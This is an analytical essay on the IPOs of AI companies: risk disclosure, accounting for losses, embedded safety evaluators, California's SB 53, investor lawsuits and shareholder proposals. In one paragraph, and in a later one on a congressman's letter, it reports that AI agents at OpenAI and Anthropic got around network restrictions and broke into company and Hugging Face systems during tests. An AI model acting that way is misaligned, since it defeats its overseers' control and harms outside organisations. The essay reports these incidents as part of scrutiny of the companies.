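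Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Misaligned models could undermine that work. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a flaw in one generation of Claude could pass into the next and compound in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic also said it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened.

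Automated research is both central to how Anthropic hopes to make money and a source of danger. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. An investor who noticed only the warning about human extinction could miss that Anthropic's growth depends on a process that, by the company's own account, might advance faster than its safeguards.

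In another disclosure, Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Compulsory insurance for companies that can't pay for the harm they cause would therefore do less to make shareholders face the full cost than it does in Shavell's model, unless the government covered the rest.

### How much profit Anthropic would give up

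A buyer also needs to know what Anthropic would do when safety costs money. Its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public's, so they may not always choose the more profitable course. But the prospectus gives little idea of how much profit they would give up for safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) described a version of the prospectus that reporters saw before publication. In it, Anthropic reportedly called the returns on its safety spending unclear and stressed that it had to keep releasing models to stay competitive.

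Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to make it look like a normal company. As he reads it, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Mills considers the prospectus unusually candid. Both judgments are reasonable, because Mills was comparing it with the prospectuses of other companies going public, none of which had given such extreme warnings, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere.

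A shareholder who wanted to use the break-even formula would need to know the probability of the risks a company lists, but the SEC's rules don't require the company to estimate it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That estimate covers AI from every developer, and the shareholder would need to know how much Anthropic's own choices add to the danger.

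In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026), the Associated Press questioned whether anyone could hold the company to its public purpose. Experts it interviewed noted that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Anthropic has promised to put at least 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and its founders say they will give away 80% of their wealth. These promises show some willingness to part with money, but keeping them would not stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model.

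### How other companies describe AI risk

SpaceX used 38 pages of a prospectus of more than 250 for risk warnings, according to Ortutay, and these covered rockets and satellites as well as xAI. Warnings took up about 15% of its document and 28% of Anthropic's. Page counts are a crude measure, since a company can hide an important fact in a long list. But people buying SpaceX shares had particular reason to want a full account of xAI. *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI's Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX's IPO* reported that, before the prospectus came out, former OpenAI employees wrote to investors about "unpriced risks" from xAI's poor record on safety. One of the groups behind the letter was Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit co-founded by the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler.

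Courts judge materiality against the whole business, so combining companies can make a problem at one of them less likely to require disclosure. A $2 billion loss at xAI would be about 0.1% of SpaceX's $2 trillion value. If xAI were a separate company worth $100 billion, the same loss would be 2% of its value and much harder to leave out of its disclosures.

The older listed companies have warned shareholders about AI for years, in milder terms. In its annual report for 2018, Alphabet said that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal problems that hurt its brands and revenue. Microsoft warned in the same year that algorithms might be flawed and data biased. Their later reports added possible effects on human rights, privacy and employment. Meta has warned about misinformation, deepfakes and bias, and that its spending on AI might not pay off. Each company was explaining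 how harm to others could lead to lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation.

In May 2023, Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Alphabet's next annual report still described AI's dangers mainly as threats to its reputation and finances. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so ordinary problems with Gemini matter less to its shareholders than problems with Claude do to Anthropic's. But extinction would ruin both companies, so a reader can learn very little about which is more dangerous from the difference in their wording. That difference probably has more to do with Anthropic's reputation for caution, which it uses to attract business customers.

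### How Anthropic lost both $567 million and $23.3 billion

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the prospectus on 2 November. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had revenue of $17 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion. Both loss figures are correct, but the net loss also includes non-operating items and taxes.

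The operating loss is the cost of running the business, such as computing and salaries, minus the quarter's revenue. It was about 3% of revenue, and Anthropic blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The net loss also includes gains and losses on the company's financing. Most of the remaining $22.7 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

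A company can report a large loss because its value has risen. Suppose it borrows $1 billion by issuing notes that let the lender take 100 million shares instead of repayment. At $10 a share, the lender's claim is worth $1 billion. If the price rises to $30, the claim is worth $3 billion, and a company that values its notes at current prices must record the extra $2 billion as a loss, although it has paid nobody anything. If the price then fell to $20, the company would record a gain of $1 billion.

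The loss reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, who will own a smaller share of a more valuable company. At the IPO price, Amazon's notes could convert into about 1.5 billion new Anthropic shares, which would reduce everyone else's stake by about a tenth. Investors who want to know how much of Anthropic they own should count those shares as if they already existed. To judge whether the business covers its costs, they should look at the operating loss. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already, so he dismissed an earlier loss of about $80 billion.

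Before the results came out, Mowshowitz also cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 11% on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which would be a profit of about $1.8 billion. Companies choose which costs to exclude from adjusted figures, and often exclude employees' stock pay. Within a week, a small investor could have read that Anthropic made $1.8 billion, lost $567 million or lost $23.3 billion in the same three months.

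Financial news sites can misinterpret company disclosures. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Q3 2026 Operating Loss Comes In at $567 Million* (2026) treated the operating loss as the amount of cash the company had burned. The two can differ because operating costs can include items that use no cash, such as stock pay, and leave out much of the cash spent on equipment. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of the year was positive $3.9 billion.

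Anthropic's future bills are also easy to underestimate. It reported $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this figure excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, or around 15% of the combined total. The company can afford these bills if its revenue keeps growing quickly, which is a buyer's main bet.

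### Who reads company filings

Very few people seem to read company filings when they come out, even annual reports that take months to prepare. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017), Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald counted requests to EDGAR, the SEC's online database. After they removed automated downloads, the average company's annual report attracted about 28 requests in total on the day of filing and the day after. People can also get filings from other websites, but 28 is still a very small number. Anthropic's prospectus certainly had a much larger audience.

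Length and difficult language seem to put small investors off. *The Effects of Reporting Complexity on Small and Large Investor Trading* (Miller, 2010) found that longer and less readable annual reports were associated with less trading around their release, mostly because small investors traded less. This doesn't prove that the writing was the cause, since complicated companies may put small investors off in other ways. An experiment by Kristina Rennekamp (2012) is better evidence that wording matters. She gave small investors the same news in more and less readable versions, and they reacted more strongly to the more readable one, whether the news was good or bad.

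Many investors would struggle even with a clear document. For a study that the SEC sent to Congress in 2012, the Library of Congress reviewed earlier surveys and concluded that American retail investors lacked basic financial literacy. An investor who finds compound interest difficult will not work out the effect of convertible notes on her own. Chatbots should help, since they can now summarise a prospectus and answer questions about it, but they can't supply facts that the company left out.

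Ordinary investors may not need to read much of a company's filings, because professional investors do. If professionals find bad news in a filing and sell, the share price falls, and ordinary investors who then buy pay less without knowing why. This is one of the best arguments for requiring disclosures that few ordinary people read. Professional scrutiny protects ordinary investors' money reasonably well, but it tells them little about what the company could do to the world, because professionals have no financial reason to study harm that won't affect the share price. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of "Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity" Ahead of IPO* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's technology is unusually hard for public investors to judge even on financial grounds.

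Savers in index funds get still less from disclosure, because their funds buy by formula.

### Buying shares before a company lists

Some people bought into AI companies before any prospectus existed. They usually invested through a special purpose vehicle, a company or partnership that pools investors' money to buy shares in one private company. The investor owns part of the vehicle, which may own the shares directly or own only part of another vehicle that holds them. Each layer can charge fees. If a vehicle takes 5% of a $10,000 investment upfront and 20% of any profit, and the shares then double, the investor ends up with $17,200 instead of $20,000.

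An investor who buys shares in a private company may own nothing, because these companies often forbid shareholders to transfer stock without approval. In 2026, Anthropic warned that some shares sold without its approval might be void, so it wouldn't recognise the buyer as a shareholder. The buyer could try to recover her money from the seller, but she would have no claim on the company.

Investors can also gain exposure to private companies through tokens. In June 2025, the brokerage Robinhood offered European customers digital tokens linked to OpenAI and SpaceX. OpenAI said that the tokens were not OpenAI equity and that it had not approved any transfer of shares. Each token is a contract whose value follows the shares, so its holder also depends on the issuer to honour it.

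Even lawful pooled funds could be very poor value. Destiny Tech100, a listed fund whose largest holding was SpaceX, traded at more than $100 a share in April 2024, when its most recent public accounts valued its holdings at about $5 a share. Buyers at that price either hadn't read the accounts or expected to resell their shares for more.

Listing removed most of these problems for SpaceX and Anthropic, since anyone can now buy real shares at a public price. Inexperienced buyers can still mistake a look-alike for the real stock, so Financer's *Anthropic IPO* advises them to check the company's name and ticker symbol, ANT.

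### Requests to the SEC about OpenAI

On 12 May 2026, before OpenAI had announced any filing, ten state attorneys general wrote to the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, asking the agency to make sure that buyers of OpenAI's shares are fully informed. Their letter concerned reported overlaps between Sam Altman's personal investments and companies that do business with OpenAI. They argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" once OpenAI joined the stock indices, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). About a week earlier, SOC Investment Group had asked the SEC to examine whether SpaceX's accounts were reliable.

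EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, sent the SEC a letter about OpenAI's governance. Two of its members, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, set out the risks that they want OpenAI to disclose:

- The OpenAI Foundation has sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term that the company's articles of incorporation don't define.
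- The foundation could sell its entire financial stake and still control the board.
- California's attorney general, who approved the 2025 restructuring on conditions, has an investigation of OpenAI under way.
- No independent appraiser confirmed that the foundation received fair value in the restructuring, so a court or regulator could order OpenAI to give it more shares.

The last point matters most to a buyer's finances. If a court raised the foundation's stake from 26% to 30% by ordering OpenAI to issue new shares, every other shareholder's stake would shrink by a little over 5%. Aguilar and Bracy want the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI has disclosed such possibilities. They also object to an SEC proposal that would require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations at their IPOs.

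The coalition is mainly concerned with whether OpenAI keeps its promises to the public, but it had to present that concern as a risk to shareholders because the SEC's disclosure rules exist chiefly to protect them. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) argues more directly that no company should warn of a catastrophe for humanity and then sell shares before a public authority has the power to assess the danger or stop deployment. The SEC has no such power, so meeting that demand would require an act of Congress.

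The SEC does not appear to have replied publicly to the coalition. SEC staff may have raised the same points privately with OpenAI, but the agency publishes its correspondence about a prospectus only after the review ends. OpenAI must make its prospectus public at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many of the coalition's questions OpenAI has answered in it.

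## Whether investors can check what the companies say

Suppose an AI company tells a shareholder that its revenue was $17 billion and that its safeguards are adequate. She can understand both claims but can't verify either herself. An accountant can check the revenue against invoices, contracts and bank records, and two competent accountants should arrive at nearly the same figure. There is no agreed measure or pass mark for the safeguards, and the claim that they are adequate could be false for years before anything went visibly wrong.

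### Goods that buyers can't judge

Economists sort goods by when the buyer finds out how good they are. A buyer can inspect clothes before paying but has to drink a wine to know whether she likes it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced credence goods, whose quality she can't judge even after using them. Repairs are a common example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) write in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers who have paid the bill still worry that the work was unnecessary or never done.

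AI safety is only partly a credence good, meaning a good whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. Customers soon notice if a chatbot invents court cases, but a low chance of disaster is much harder to observe. Suppose an investor thinks a company's practices are equally likely to carry a 1% or a 0.1% chance of disaster each year. Ten years without a disaster are about 90% likely in the first case and 99% likely in the second, so afterward she should still think there is a 48% chance that the annual risk is 1%.

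An AI company may not know how safe its own systems are. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents got around network restrictions during internal training and tests between May and July 2026. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found the break-ins that it later described in its prospectus.

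Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, used an experiment with 936 participants to test what keeps sellers honest. In theory, it should be enough either to make sellers liable for providing a treatment that solves the buyer's problem or to let buyers verify which treatment they received. In the experiment, liability helped a great deal and verifiability hardly at all. This is discouraging for AI, because outside inspection mostly provides verifiability, and liability is weakest for disasters too large for the company to pay for.

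### Who does the checking

Since small shareholders can't inspect an AI company, they depend on other people to do it.

| Who checks | What they see | Who pays | What they can do if they object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial auditors | Accounting records, contracts, and confirmations from banks and customers | The company | Refuse to approve the accounts, or resign, which a listed company must announce |
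| Nonprofit evaluators working inside Anthropic | Much of what the company's own risk staff see | Donors | Publish their findings, apart from what Anthropic redacts |
| Nonprofit evaluators working inside OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records | Donors, though OpenAI provides computing | Appeal to executives and a board committee, and publish with redactions |
| Researchers who score safety policies | Published documents | Mostly donors | Publish a low score |
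| California officials | Safety policies, incident reports and employees' complaints | Taxpayers | Seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| The board of a public benefit corporation | Anything in the company | The company | Change what the company does |

Auditors test a sample of transactions and give an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects. Because the company pays them, they have a reason to be lenient. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid billions of dollars of debt. In 2002, Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, set up a board to inspect their work, and made independent directors responsible for hiring them. Auditors also can't own shares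 in a client, and investors can sue them over accounts they approved in a prospectus.

Quarterly figures such as Anthropic's $17 billion get at most a lighter review, because the full audit is annual. Auditors also don't test whether a company's models are safe, though they would check whether it had set aside enough money for a lawsuit over a dangerous one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, has tested AI models for several years, usually by agreement with their developers. It wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised something closer to an audit, committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman promised the same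 for OpenAI.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this access, and argued that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

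Those redactions have already limited what readers can check. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR doesn't profit when Anthropic's share price rises.

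METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. It also needs the companies to keep inviting it back, and in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR admitted that this had affected its work. It offered companies a "silent exit option" and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Anthropic could also withdraw METR's access at any time.

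METR does publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. An investor who had read only Anthropic's report could not easily have discovered this.

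On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most capable and least tested. But it will report which requests OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The foundation can remove the commercial company's directors, so the committee is much better placed than any shareholder to act on bad news.

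Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with something awkward to reveal may well stay quiet under that rule. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the company chose credible partners but has not kept Altman's promise, and that seems right.

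Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its practices. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, an outsider at most AI companies can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. The companies also have a lot of choice over who examines them. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. In a letter that month, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had withheld logs of its models' break-ins and had not fully answered most of his questions, including how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits. A small shareholder couldn't get that information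 by asking either.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models, which would give them a good reason to let inspectors in. But if the credence-goods experiment is any guide, the proposal would weaken liability, which works, in exchange for outside checking, which mostly doesn't. Much would also depend on whether certifiers competed for clients by being thorough or by being lenient. Ball recognises the danger of lenient certification and tries to guard against it.

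### Safety policies and the law

An investor can at least read a company's published safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't just the result of an impossible standard.

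The scores record what a company has committed to in writing, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that it is 34% safe, or about twice as safe as the median company. A careless company with a good policy would outscore a careful one with a vague policy. Most of the policies also use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so an outsider often can't tell whether a company has kept its word. A policy may also not reveal gaps in practice, such as the one reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

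Companies can also change their policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures, according to *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026). The company argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but an investor who had bought shares privately in January because of the commitment had no way to enforce it.

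SB 53, the California law behind the publication and reporting rules mentioned earlier, gives these policies some legal force. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- follow the safety policy they publish, and explain any material change within 30 days;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
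- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This suits a shareholder who worries about harm to others better than securities law does, because a false statement can violate SB 53 without costing investors money. But the law doesn't require an outside audit, and companies can redact trade secrets from what they publish. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is also legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. Only the attorney general can seek fines, and the maximum is $1 million, which is less than Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter. Damage to its reputation would probably deter a company more than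 the fine.

Employees are likely to spot a false statement first, but SB 53's whistleblower protection might not cover an engineer whose job isn't to assess or manage risk. The SEC runs a broader programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. An employee could use it to report that her company had misled investors about safety, but not to report a danger the company had described honestly.

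OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so Delaware law also requires them to send shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how they have promoted their public benefit and the interests of the people they affect. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and its assessment of how well the company did. Unless its charter or bylaws require more, the company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider verify it. Because the board chooses the standards, it could measure progress by the number of safety tests run and report success even in a year when the company released a dangerous model.

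### Suing over false statements

Investors can sue a company that misleads them. Under the Securities Act of 1933, someone who bought shares in a public offering can recover money if the prospectus was materially false or misleading, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they show they took reasonable care. If Anthropic's share price fell from $83 to $40 because its prospectus had concealed a serious failure, a buyer of ten shares could recover up to $430. For later statements, such as annual reports and interviews, investors usually have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

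A company takes a legal risk if it falsely claims to have tested every model before release. Saying "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is much safer because it is an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a prospectus is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable if it omits important facts about the basis for its opinion, for example that its own safety team had called the tests unreliable. But investors would first have to learn of the omission, which is harder when evaluators redact their reports and employees stay silent.

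Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a listed company is not liable in a private lawsuit for a prediction if it identified the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors lose unless they prove that the speaker knew the prediction was false. This protection doesn't cover IPOs, cases brought by the SEC, or statements about present facts. It therefore didn't cover Anthropic's first prospectus, but it could cover a prediction next year that the company's safeguards will be able to handle its next model.

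How much investors can recover depends on how far the share price fell when the truth came out. If a company lied about a danger to other people and the truth never affected the share price, shareholders would have no loss to claim. Settlements also come partly from the company's own money, so its current shareholders pay part of them. SpaceX also limits its shareholders' ability to sue.

The SEC can bring its own cases, and it has done so over exaggerated claims about AI:

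- In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them to settle charges that they had overstated their use of AI.
- In June 2024, the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million, partly through false claims about its AI.
- In January 2025, it settled with Presto Automation, a listed company whose drive-through ordering system relied on another company's technology and far more human help than Presto had disclosed.
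- In April 2025, it charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases. Contract workers had been completing them by hand.

These cases concerned whether a product worked as advertised, which investigators could determine by examining it. None involved a frontier developer's claim that its models were safe, which would be far harder to disprove.

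### What share prices can reveal

Professional investors can do some of the checking for everyone through their trading, and for some dangers this works impressively. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded on 28 January 1986, shares in Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, fell about 12% that day, while shares in the shuttle's other main contractors fell only about 3%. A presidential commission took more than four months to report that a seal in one of the boosters had failed. The economists Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin studied the episode in *The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market* (2003).

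Traders could make money from working out who was responsible for the Challenger disaster, since Thiokol stood to lose contracts and pay damages. They have no such reason to study harm that an AI company would never pay for.

The market is even worse at pricing the risk of human extinction. A trader who discovered a 10% chance that a company's AI system would kill everyone next year could short the company's shares, which means borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. But if the disaster happened, she wouldn't be alive to collect, and if it didn't, she might lose money. She could profit if other traders came to share her fear in time, but then she would be betting on their opinions.

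Someone who expects the world to end can bet on it by taking the money first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If many people expected to die soon, they would want to borrow more or save less, and interest rates would rise.

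Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish built on this idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. In a standard economic model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

r = ρ + δ + γ·g,

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 4%. If AI instead made consumption grow by 10% a year, the rate would be 11%, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. So both a disaster and an enormous boom should push up long-term rates as soon as investors expect them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term rates do tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. In 2023, they concluded from the low rates of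 the time that markets did not expect AI of either kind in the next few decades. Yields on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds have risen since, to around 2.5% for much of 2025, but government borrowing and central banks could easily explain a change of that size.

The method has other weaknesses. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. Even a well-informed trader who expects rates to rise may not bet on it, because being proved right could take years. A high rate also wouldn't show whether investors expected AI to make them rich or to kill them.

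*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, although a simple account would predict a rise. In their model, the fall means that investors lowered their expectations of growth, or thought that extinction or extreme abundance had become less likely. The sample of releases is small, and a lot of other news moves bond yields over a few weeks. Even if shareholders could interpret interest rates perfectly, they would learn about AI as a whole, not whether Anthropic is more careful than xAI.

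Event studies, which compare a share's movement after some news with the rest of the market, could show whether share prices respond to individual companies' safety failures. Such studies are scarce, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares when their models broke into other organisations' systems. One of the most famous falls in an AI developer's shares came in February 2023, when Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed its chatbot, Bard, making a mistake about a space telescope. Microsoft had unveiled its own AI search engine the day before, so investors were probably more worried that Google was falling behind than that its chatbot was unreliable. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors can account for risk when they value companies, but more often reward speed. If that happened with Alphabet, the fall in its shares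 gave it a reason to move faster.

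## What shareholders can change by voting or selling

Shareholders influence a company when they cause it to do something it would not otherwise have done. They can try to do this through voice, which includes voting, submitting proposals, suing and talking to executives, or through exit, which means selling shares or refusing to buy them. The terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

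A shareholder lawsuit led Alphabet to create a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. Alphabet had agreed to the committee months earlier to settle the suit, which concerned its compliance with antitrust law. In 2026, a shareholder proposal called for making the board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, and Alphabet replied that it had already created the new committee. A data vendor's analysis, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), mistakenly suggests that the proposal prompted the committee's creation.

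### How a shareholder proposal works

SEC Rule 14a-8 requires a listed company to print qualifying shareholders' proposals in its proxy statement. The rule dates to 1942, according to the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow (2026). To qualify, a shareholder must have held $25,000 of the stock for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. The shareholder gets 500 words to make the case, and the board prints a reply, which nearly always recommends voting against the proposal. Someone who bought ten Anthropic shares at the IPO owns too little to submit a proposal, and even a buyer with $25,000 of stock would have to wait until November 2027.

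Most shareholder proposals are advisory because Delaware law gives the power to manage a company to its board. A resolution ordering the company to withhold a model would intrude on that power, so shareholders usually request a report instead. They can pass binding bylaws, but Delaware's Supreme Court held in *CA v. AFSCME* (2008) that bylaws should govern how directors make decisions and can't force them to act against their duties. Companies may also exclude proposals about ordinary business, which often includes product decisions.

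A board can ignore a shareholder proposal even if most shareholders support it, though its members then risk losing votes at the next election. Yonca Ertimur, Fabrizio Ferri and Stephen Stubben (2010) found that the share of majority-supported governance proposals that boards carried out roughly doubled between 1997 and 2004, to more than 40%. Only about 7% of the shareholder proposals voted on in 2026 won a majority, and none of the environmental ones did, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

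A shareholder proposal can have more effect before the vote, because the company may offer the sponsor something to withdraw it. *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' right to submit proposals through 2027, even if the SEC abolishes the rule that protects it. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, had filed a proposal asking for this, and *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) describes the agreement as a settlement. This is unusually clear evidence of influence, since Microsoft made the promise in response to the proposal, although the promise required little of the company.

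Large investors can also make requests in private. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li examined 2,152 such requests by one large fund manager. The manager recorded 18% of them as successful, although some of those companies might have made the changes anyway.

### AI proposals from 2024 to 2026

Shareholders have voted on dozens of proposals about AI, and the table lists some of the most important. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold most of the votes, so the official results understate other shareholders' support for the proposals. For 2026, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* and Mr. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results* estimate that support by assuming that insiders cast all their supervoting shares against each proposal, then subtracting those votes. This method gives the highest support among other shareholders that the totals allow. The estimates for 2024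 come from the proposals' sponsor.

| Company and meeting | What the proposal asked for | Support | Support without insiders' votes | What the company did or said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% | No controlling holder | Published AI principles in June 2024 and joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July |
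| Meta, May 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | About 17% | About 54% | Announced in January 2025 that it would end third-party fact-checking in the US |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | About 18% | About 46% | Opposed a related proposal in 2026 |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on the risks of using data improperly to develop AI | About 36% | No controlling holder | Opposed a similar proposal in 2025 |
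| Microsoft, December 2025 | A report on the use of data in AI | 13.4% | No controlling holder | Opposed it |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | A report on whether its human rights checks work | 26.3% | No controlling holder | Faces a similar proposal on 8 December 2026 |
| Amazon, May 2026 | A report on how it will meet its climate goals as AI uses more energy | 18.4% | No controlling holder | Said it already disclosed enough |
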